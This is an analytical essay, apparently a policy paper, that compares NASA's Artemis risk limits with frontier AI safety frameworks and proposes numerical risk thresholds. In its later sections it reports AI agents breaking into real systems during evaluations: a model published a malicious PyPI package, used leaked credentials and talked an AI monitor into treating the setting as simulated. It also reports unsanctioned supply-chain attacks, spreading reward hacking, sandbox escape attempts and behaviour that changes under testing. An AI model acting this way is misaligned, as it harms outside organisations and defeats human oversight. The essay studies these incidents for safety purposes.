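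A long-term goal for Artemis would make more sense if NASA tied it to versions of the hardware instead of a number of flights. NASA had already done something similar with its other requirements. The first Starship lander had to meet an initial set that would permit an early landing, and later landers had to meet a set intended for sustained operations. NASA could likewise require 1 in 30 for the first landings, 1 in 60 for the next version of the lander and 1 in 120 for regular trips to a Moon base. (The last two figures are invented.) Designers would know the stricter limit before they began work, when changes are cheapest.

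NASA analyses whether a lander's crew could survive events such as a fire, but according to New Space Economy, the auditors found that these studies come too late to influence the design much. The studies also pay little attention to how a crew would survive for days in a damaged vehicle. A goal for the next version could include specific abilities, such as a second way into the cabin or a means of rescue, which reviewers can check more easily than a small probability.

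The weakness of this approach is that a new version also brings new faults. Its calculated risk might fall from 1 in 30 to 1 in 60 while the risk analysts had missed rose. The acquirer would have to choose a new safety margin each time, and with so few flights it would rarely find out whether the margin was large enough.

### The added test in Earth orbit

NASA originally planned to land astronauts on Artemis III, the flight after Artemis II. In its report for 2025, the safety panel judged this plan high risk because of a "stacking of firsts", according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. The mission would have depended on a new lander, new spacesuits and refuelling in space. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel formally recommended re-examining the mission and possibly spreading its firsts over several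 flights. Michael Griffin, a former NASA Administrator, told the House Science Committee that the plan's risk to the crew "should be considered unacceptable".

On 27 February 2026 Isaacman turned Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit, where Orion will dock with one or both landers. He moved the first landing to Artemis IV.

This looks like a reasonably practicable improvement. Engineers can test the vehicles together much closer to Earth, and the crew will not need the lander to get back. The sacrifice seems small. NASA was already aiming to land in 2028 and has kept that date. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that SpaceX had privately told NASA in autumn 2025 that Starship could not carry out a crewed landing in June 2027, so the extra flight fills time when no landing was possible. NASA still has to pay for another mission, but that cost would have been hard to call disproportionate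 to the benefit.

But the test carries its own risk. Dinner (2026), in *Four astronauts, 3 spacecraft, 2 weeks in orbit*, expects it to be the most complicated mission in NASA's history. Suppose it has a 1 in 120 chance of killing its crew, which is what the landing limits leave for everything except lunar operations. Two landings at 1 in 30 carry a combined risk of about 8 in 120. To save as many crews on average as it would lose, the test would have to reduce that combined risk by an eighth, to about 1 in 34 per landing. Given what Artemis I revealed about Orion, a reduction of that size seems plausible, and any later landings would benefit too.

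One improvement does not make the whole programme as safe as reasonably practicable. NASA requires each company to land on the Moon without a crew first, but *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that these test landers need not carry life-support systems or airlocks. Starship's test lander can also leave out the elevator, so NASA will not see whether it works on a slope. Without this equipment, the test landers will be lighter and need less propellant, so they will not test the full refuelling operation either. NASA officials told the auditors that they had excluded life support after weighing risk, cost and schedule. The practicability duty calls for this kind of comparison, but the result depends on how much weight they gave each factor.

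NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship's design meets NASA's requirement that a crew can take manual control in every phase of flight. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax* notes that astronauts used manual control on all six Apollo landings. The auditors fear that SpaceX will ask for a waiver to protect the schedule. NASA granted one for Crew Dragon, but SpaceX had flown cargo versions of Dragon for years by then, and Starship will have no comparable record of Moon landings.

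In October 2026 the panel welcomed the Earth-orbit test but said it would ask NASA to re-examine Artemis IV as well. It wants a steady flight rate and a detailed test plan for every objective. Isaacman agrees about the flight rate. *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces a speech in which he rejected the belief that "more time, more money, and flying less" make NASA's work safer. He is right that delay alone does not improve safety, but the practicability duty can require NASA to spend time and money when the safety gain would be proportionate. The Shuttle's first 25 flights also show that frequent flying is not enough to make flights safer.

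Resources for improving safety may be best spent on the ascent from the Moon, because a crew whose lander cannot return to Orion cannot be rescued. In its uncrewed test, Starship must lift off from the surface and fire its engines, but it does not have to reach orbit. Because Blue Moon's test does include reaching orbit, NASA would find it hard to argue that such a test is impracticable in principle, and would have to show why it would be disproportionately costly for Starship.

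## Frontier AI: the risk limits that exist

NASA's limits, from 1 in 30 for a Moon landing to 1 in 750 for a mature station vehicle, are all probabilities of a defined harm. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also set limits, but these mostly describe what a model can do. Neither the European Union's code of practice nor the current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set a maximum probability of catastrophe. None of these documents pairs a threshold for a new system with a stricter goal for that system later, although Google DeepMind's framework has two levels that look similar.

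### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable likelihood of a stated harm. A capability threshold is an ability that requires the developer to add safeguards once a model has it.

NASA's limits on P(LOC) are risk thresholds. A rule that every rocket powerful enough to reach orbit must have an escape system would set a capability threshold. For AI, a risk threshold might limit a model to adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophic biological attack. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon.

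The risk from a model depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, whether safeguards stop them and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. But developers can test capability by giving a model laboratory problems and marking its answers, whereas nobody can observe the probability of an attack.

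Frontier AI developers usually set capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies and puts capability thresholds first among the features they share.

### The rules in force

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. A statement from its drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This cut-off determines which models need scrutiny but doesn't establish whether they are too dangerous.

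A company that signs the code must write down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, it must normally define tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may add estimates of risk. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. It must send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. But the company sets the limit itself and judges whether it has met it, whereas at NASA the acquirer sets the limit and the provider must meet it.

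OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it complies with European and Californian rules. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's current policy is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). All three companies have thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks.

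| Text | What triggers action | What the company must then do | What applies below the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The company finds a risk unacceptable under its own criteria | Withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess | Light tests during development, monitoring after release |
| OpenAI (own policy) | "High" or "Critical" capability | At High, have sufficient safeguards before release. At Critical, have them during development, and halt until it has specified adequate ones | Its safety advisers may recommend no further action |
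| Google DeepMind | "Tracked" or "Critical" capability level | Release the model only after judging the remaining risk acceptable | It deems the risk acceptable, and retests if capabilities change materially |
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | Apply its planned safeguards, then publish its assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead | Risk Reports every three to six months |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them in time. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It now recommends strict standards to the whole industry without promising to follow them alone. It will still delay a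 model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer thought it had a significant lead.

### Severity without probability

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its governance framework also covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of most of these harms, but it does not state the highest probability it would accept. HSE's limit for major industrial accidents, which also starts at about 50 deaths, does include a maximum frequency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's policy 0 per cent on whether it expresses its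 risk tolerance as a severity and a probability.

The companies use phrases where NASA would use a number. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind must reduce it to "an acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument". The European code requires an estimate of probability as well as severity, but "moderate" is an adequate answer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a good test of a risk threshold, which is whether several evaluators with the same resources would agree that a model has crossed it. Two careful evaluators could easily disagree about what is "acceptable". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

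Risks described in words are also hard to add up. Before one Shuttle flight, managers discussed two of 569 hazards at length without knowing the total risk. An AI developer that rates its biological risk "low" and its cyber risk "moderate" doesn't know its total risk either. The European code requires a judgement on the overall risk, but leaves each company to explain how it reaches that judgement.

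The code's safety margin comes closer to NASA's method. Companies must allow for improvements to a model after testing, abilities that the tests miss, and people who get round the safeguards. One factor the code gives as an example to consider is how accurate similar assessments were in the past. NASA used the Shuttle's record in the same way. However, the code gives no figure and requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

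Companies build their margins into the capability tests. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds so that it has warning before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic once had a sixfold buffer between current models and the next threshold, but it dropped the number in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. NASA also had very little data, but it published rough factors and explained their weaknesses.

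The companies can also loosen their limits if a competitor's safeguards are weaker. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Anthropic may use similar reasoning, but its board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision in which the comparison plays a major part.

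This allowance makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if an equivalent is freely available. But Koessler and colleagues warned that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to do so. NASA's thresholds contain no such allowance, and a more dangerous rocket elsewhere would not make a NASA crew any safer.

### Two levels of danger

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second level, called Tracked Capability Levels, for abilities that could lead to significant but less than severe harm. Its existing Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. A model at a critical level needs a safety case as well as the usual assessment of the remaining risk. OpenAI's two levels are similar. A model has High biological capability if it can help a novice create a known threat, and Critical capability if it can help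 an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

Both companies' levels rank dangers by seriousness, whereas NASA's two numbers apply to the same danger at two stages in a vehicle's life. An AI model whose risk never changes can therefore stay acceptable indefinitely under either company's framework, unless the company revises its criteria. More capable new models must meet stricter requirements, but the stronger safeguards may only keep the risk from rising.

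Google DeepMind's scheme is closer to the British one than to NASA's, because it treats the risk from a model below both levels as acceptable, and NASA has no equivalent.

### Duties to keep improving

None of the texts contains a general duty like NASA's requirement that a system be as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP), though some contain parts of it. OpenAI expects to "continuously improve" its safeguards but does not commit to any particular improvement.

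Companies that sign the European Commission's code must keep their frameworks at least up to the state of the art, and review them at least once a year after releasing a model. According to the code's preamble, they will often have to use state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard resembles the good-practice minimum in British law, and it becomes stricter as the field develops better methods. But the code's safeguards are meant to make the risk acceptable, and once a company has done that, the code does not require it to look for further cheap reductions.

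Google DeepMind weighs safety measures against how much they would hold back innovation. It recommends moderate security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because stronger security would hold back innovation too much. For models that could fully automate its own AI research, it recommends much stronger security despite the effect on innovation, provided the whole field adopts it. HSE similarly expects employers to sacrifice more when the risk is greater, but it also makes them justify rejecting a measure, which Google DeepMind's framework does not require of the company.

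Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has more in common with NASA's improvement range. It is a public list of ambitious goals for better safeguards. Anthropic reports whether it has met them and, when it has, sets new ones. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them just because it is failing to reach them. NASA's goal is a level of risk, whereas Anthropic's goals are pieces of work, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems. Checking whether a company has finished a piece of work is easier than checking whether a risk has fallen to 1 in 750, but a company could finish everything on its list without knowing how much safer it had become.

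Anthropic's "general upleveling" rule is the closest of these provisions to ASARP. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. For the imaginary capsule whose cheap valve was still in its box, such a rule would help only if a rival had already fitted the valve, whereas ASARP would require the valve even if no rival had.

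### Proposals for numerical limits

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They left open whether to define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in some other way. The following month, Koessler and colleagues proposed using both capability and risk. A company would first decide how much risk was acceptable, then work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. American nuclear regulators set a precedent by using safety goals to help decide which new requirements to impose on power stations.

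Suppose, for example, that a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophic biological attack. Suppose also that analysts estimate that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The permitted increase is then 1 in 100,000 per group, so the capability threshold is the ability to double a group's chances. If a model multiplied each group's chances by ten, safeguards would have to remove eight-ninths of the added risk.

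The answer depends heavily on guesses. If 100 groups were making attempts, the same limit would allow a model to improve each group's chances by only 10 per cent. But the calculation shows that the number of groups is the guess that matters, and a government may have intelligence about it that a company lacks.

Koessler and colleagues do not propose a value for the limit. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose one. They also survey the limits other industries have chosen. American aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits they cite range from 1 in 1 million a year to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference.

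Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest probability per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a developer that adopted the Dutch rule would need a limit below 1 in a billion a year. It would take about 2.3 billion years without an accident to demonstrate even 1 in a billion from experience with 90 per cent confidence, so the evidence would have to come almost entirely from models of how attacks and failures happen.

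A regulator would also have to decide whether a limit covers each type of risk or all of them together. American launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If AI regulators applied one industry's total to each type of AI risk separately, they would permit several times as much risk as they intended. They would also have to choose the period a limit covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years and so fall outside it.

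### The dispute over numbers

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that such thresholds directly concern potential harm to society. A capability threshold may target an ability that turns out to be harmless, or allow far more risk from one ability than from another. They also argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

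Koessler and colleagues give the main argument against relying on such limits, which is that the risks of frontier AI are extremely hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Google DeepMind likewise says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

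Koessler and colleagues also expect companies to produce artificially low risk estimates if a limit would otherwise block a release. NASA's early estimates for the Shuttle's boosters show that this danger is real. One remedy they suggest is to divide an estimate among separate assessors. For a biological weapon, one assessor could estimate how much a model helps with the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, multiplying, preparing and releasing the agent. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the total towards a desired answer.

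The difficulty of estimating risk is a strong reason not to base a release decision on a number alone, which NASA does not do either, but a much weaker reason to have no number at all. A company that calls a risk acceptable must already believe that its probability is low enough. If the company never states that probability, outsiders cannot challenge it or compare it with later events.

### ALARP in AI safety cases

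A developer can try to make a system as safe as reasonably practicable without first agreeing on a maximum risk, and several authors have proposed the British version of this duty, ALARP, for AI. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) recommends using it to choose safeguards for models that write software, because the safeguards' costs and benefits vary from one system to another. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) covers neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical engineering. It defines model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, and also counts benefits so that engineers can compare a new model with the alternatives. Both papers use ALARP in the usual way, to weigh the benefits of a technical choice against its costs.

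Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) extend the principle to catastrophic risks from frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticize existing AI safety cases for focusing on the moment of release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft don't crash. Their example safety case covers biological and other weapons, as well as models that deceive their developers, and includes evidence from development, release and later monitoring. NASA takes a similar view of ASARP.

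Their use of ALARP works for existential catastrophes only if somebody first puts a finite value on the harm or sets a level of risk at which to stop. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing such a catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They offer ALARP to ease this problem, because a developer could release the model once the cost of reducing the risk further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth more than any finite cost, so no safety measure is disproportionate and the developer can never stop adding them.

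Feakins and colleagues also compare companies' capability levels with safety integrity levels, the grades that engineers assign to protective systems. Engineers choose an integrity level by assessing the risk and working out how much the protection must reduce it, whereas a capability level does not specify the size of the reduction. Feakins and colleagues do cite one measured reduction, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method to cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. This result is useful, but it measures how often a model misbehaves in tests rather than how likely it is to cause a disaster.

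Feakins and colleagues mention NASA only as a user of a notation for drawing safety arguments. Koessler and colleagues cite Volume 2 of NASA's handbook as an example of an American aerospace body using ALARP. They describe ALARP as a framework with two stacked thresholds, which is roughly the British arrangement, not NASA's. They do not discuss the safety goal or the compulsory upgrades that lead to it.

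## Frontier AI: a trial application of NASA's scheme

NASA's method can produce two risk limits for an AI model. The limits and probabilities in the following example are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

This trial applies the scheme to a model that works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The risk to limit is that, in a given year, the model breaks into an outside organisation's systems without permission and causes at least $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same sum for a single incident.

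Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 1 in 2,000 a year and the goal at 1 in 20,000. With 20 such models in service, the expected rate would be one incident every hundred years at the threshold and one every thousand years at the goal. HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year, which is stricter than this threshold. The difference is reasonable because HSE's limit concerns deaths, not financial losses.

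The regulator then needs a safety performance factor to allow for accidents that analysts have missed or underestimated. Frontier AI is new technology, and competition puts its developers under significant time pressure. As with Artemis, NASA's table therefore gives a factor of 3 or 5, depending on whether safety comes before cost and schedule. There is some evidence for the higher figure. Anthropic trained two versions of its Claude Mythos 5 model and released the one its employees found more usable, although it had scored slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended. Benjamin and colleagues also consider a factor of 5 typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience. The requirement on known risk is therefore:

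requirement = 1/2,000 ÷ 5 = 1/10,000 a year

| Factor | Conditions in NASA's table | Limit on known risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Significant time pressure, but safety has priority and management is inclusive | 1 in 6,000 |
| 5 | Significant time pressure, and cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | Extreme time pressure, safety well below cost or schedule, and technology well beyond existing knowledge | 1 in 20,000 |

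With a factor of 10, the model's known risk would have to be as low as the long-term goal before release. One could defend that choice, since nobody understands well why models fail. NASA's factors also depend on a thorough analysis of the known risk, which doesn't exist for AI agents, so 5 is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

### How many trials the limit needs

If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below p, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

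n ≈ ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

Showing that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

Testing for a modest risk takes a manageable number of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that it takes 299 trials without a failure to show that a risk is no higher than 1 in 100, and notes that one existing benchmark has 520 prompts. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same formula to self-driving cars, where fatal accidents are rare and far more testing is needed. It estimates that human drivers have at most one fatal accident in 250 million kilometres, so a self-driving car would need to drive about 750 million kilometres without one to show that it was at least as safe.

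The requirement in the example is a yearly one, so a trial is a whole year of service, and 30,000 trials would take 30,000 years. Analysts would have to divide the accident into steps, as they do in PRA, and test the steps they can. Suppose the model carries out a million long runs a year with internet access. Monitors miss one break-in in ten, and one missed break-in in a million causes $1 billion in damage. If a is the chance of a break-in per run, then:

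annual risk = 1,000,000 × a × 1/10 × 1/1,000,000 = a/10

The requirement is met only if a is at most 1 in 1,000. About 3,000 failure-free runs would support that, which a developer could manage. But the number of runs needed depends on the assumption that one missed break-in in a million is catastrophic, which no experiment can check. If the true figure is one in 100,000, a must be at most 1 in 10,000, and the developer needs 30,000 runs.

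### The scenario that Anthropic's tests missed

The calculation also assumes that the tests include the situations in which the model is dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were trying to retrieve a secret from a fictional target in cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

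In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release tests. None of them combined a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

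In NASA's terms, this risk was underappreciated rather than unknown. Anthropic traced the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It had already described milder forms of both, much as NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals and falling foam before the Shuttle accidents.

Anthropic also misjudged the cause at first. In July it had disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. It usually continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An analyst who had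 accepted the first explanation might have fixed the network settings but not the model's faults.

The incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. The table uses Anthropic's figures.

| What counts as a trial | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every record in Anthropic's widest search, about 481 million | 7 runs with break-ins | About 1 in 69 million |
| About 141,000 cybersecurity runs that might have had internet access | 6 runs with break-ins | About 1 in 23,500 |
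| Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the exercise | Runs with a severely harmful action | 82% |

The first rate is misleadingly low, because most of those runs offered no opportunity for a break-in. The last is probably too high for ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and it also counts other harmful acts, such as faking an identity. Anthropic does not know the useful figure, which is how often real users give an agent an impossible task and an open connection. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about a third of the simulated runs. If each of those actions were a break-in, the requirement in the example would allow only about 3,000 of the year's million runs to be like the simulated ones.

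### Dependent trials and recognisable tests

The 3/p rule requires independent trials, which AI developers' tests often lack. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reported results of zero or nearly zero. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, so neither number can be used directly in the formula.

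Testing new scenarios provides far more evidence than repeating old ones. Suppose a developer reaches 30,000 runs by repeating each of 25 scenarios 1,200 times. If every repeat of a scenario ended the same way, the runs would count as only 25 trials, enough to support a claim that the risk is below about 11 per cent. Even if the correlation between repeats were only 0.1, a standard statistical correction would divide the 30,000 runs by 1 + 1,199 × 0.1, or about 121. That would leave about 248 effective trials, enough to support a claim that the risk is below about 1 in 83.

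Agents can also affect one another in use. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents to study cheating on tasks with automated checks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they would misbehave in a team, just as an engineer who tests two valves separately might miss that cold weather can freeze both.

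Unlike a valve, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. This can make the measured risk too high, because the model may take harmful actions that it would avoid if it thought the situation was real. In every simulated run in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, its written reasoning described at least part of the situation as fake. The measured risk can also be too low, which is more dangerous. Anthropic warns that more capable models may detect an evaluation and behave better during it. Thirty thousand failure-free runs of a test that the model recognises would be weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

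Developers can also weaken a test by adjusting a system until it passes. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that developers have already tuned to pass. Anthropic has rightly added scenarios based on the 2026 intrusions to its standard tests, but a future model that passes them may have learned only to avoid those particular mistakes.

### Safety growth when the model keeps changing

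Safety growth requires people to survive a failure, understand it and correct its cause. The 2026 intrusions met the first condition and partly met the others. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it removed flawed training tasks, expanded its training in good behaviour and built new monitors. The rate of severely harmful actions in its simulated exercise fell from 82 per cent for Mythos 5 to 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In another set of tests, the rate of attempts to escape a restricted environment fell from 59 per cent to zero.

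However, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 had rates of 21, 22 and 39 per cent in the same exercise, so Mythos 5 was much worse than these earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar deterioration in OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model planted malicious code in simulated software projects that were not part of its task. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) compares this rate with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested on a smaller set. GPT-5.5's clean record would therefore have been a poor basis for predicting how either successor would behave.

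Capability can also jump from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a well-defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

A more skilled model can pose more risk even if it behaves better. Suppose the model in the example just meets its requirement, and its successor is half as likely to break into a system. If the successor's skill makes each missed break-in ten times as likely to cause $1 billion in damage, the known risk rises from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, which equals the threshold and leaves no margin.

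Each new model may therefore need a new count of trials, as a redesigned lander would. Accumulating runs is easier than it is for Artemis, because an agent can complete thousands in the time a spacecraft takes to fly once. Judging how much of the evidence from earlier models still applies is harder than collecting new runs.

A regulator could account for models being replaced by applying the goal to the developer instead of to each model. If the limit tightened every year, a model released in the third year would have to meet the third-year limit from its first day. The developer can reuse monitors, test scenarios and training methods from earlier models. But this schedule would be stricter than NASA's, because it would allow no extra risk for a new design.

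### Near misses instead of accidents

Supporters of the scheme can reply that AI developers need not wait for a billion-dollar accident to find faults, because near misses can reveal the same ones. Anthropic calls the 2026 intrusions "warning shots". METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 24 incidents from public sources, most of them probably from real use. It highlights those that approached the severity needed to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside human control.

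*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents a much larger collection of 3,607 unverified user reports. An AI classifier rated 79 per cent of them negligible or minor, 17 per cent significant and 3.4 per cent severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Developers can use such reports to decide which faults to correct first. The reports are much less useful for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because users choose what to report and the estimate would have to extrapolate far beyond the worst cases in the collection.

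Near misses also help only if somebody notices them. One of the four intrusions happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after its first search had missed it. A monitor designed to catch unusually reckless behaviour flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when Anthropic tested it. Mythos 5's written reasoning had persuaded the monitor, which is also an AI model, that the surroundings were simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half the actions.

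Developers must then act on what they find. Benjamin and colleagues cite an argument that 24 successful Shuttle flights made NASA so confident that it kept fine-tuning the design until it broke. A run of harmless AI incidents could make developers similarly overconfident if managers count each one as proof that the safeguards work.

### Consent and the power to refuse

Astronauts volunteer for dangerous flights and can learn about the risks beforehand, but the organisations whose systems Claude entered had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's exercises. HSE's upper limit is ten times stricter for members of the public than for workers. If a regulator had based the example's threshold on what willing participants would accept, it might apply the same ratio to protect those who had not agreed, tightening the threshold to 1 in 20,000 a year. Dividing that by a factor of 5 would make the requirement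 on known risk 1 in 100,000 a year.

A lower risk number does not mean the public has consented to the risk, however. Someone still needs the right to accept or refuse it on the public's behalf. NASA has that role for its crews, and it stopped flying astronauts on Starliner after the 2024 mission. An AI developer is usually both the provider of the system and the acquirer who decides whether to accept its risk.

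Other organisations do parts of the acquirer's job. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but under OpenAI's framework, OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic has given METR wide access to records and employees, initially for eight weeks, to investigate the intrusions independently. This resembles NASA's independent review, but it began after the harm. A business can refuse to buy an agent, but it has little reason to consider damage to organisations it doesn't deal with. The closest equivalent to NASA would be a public body that set the threshold, chose the factor and could block a release.

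Like NASA, that body would need to choose the factor instead of leaving it to the developer. Publishing the choice would make the analysts' ignorance explicit. The European code of practice asks for an "appropriate" margin, which is hard to dispute. If a developer had to defend a factor of 3, critics could point to the 2026 intrusions and argue for 10, and everyone could see that this would tighten the limit on known risk from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 20,000. But a factor taken from old rockets and the Shuttle might look like a measurement of AI, so it is useful only if the body publishes its reasons along with the number.

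### Improvements that need no trusted number

The duty to make a system as safe as reasonably practicable depends less on estimates of total risk. In one test, AISI told GPT-6 Astra more plainly that anything not listed was outside the task. Constantin reports that full attacks then fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so a developer should use it whether the annual risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

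The two versions of Mythos 5 are a harder case. Anthropic rejected the version trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked its task. Anthropic had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazier and little evidence that they helped. The difference between the two versions' test scores was also within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake, because later experiments suggested that they reduced misbehaviour and were not particularly responsible for the laziness.

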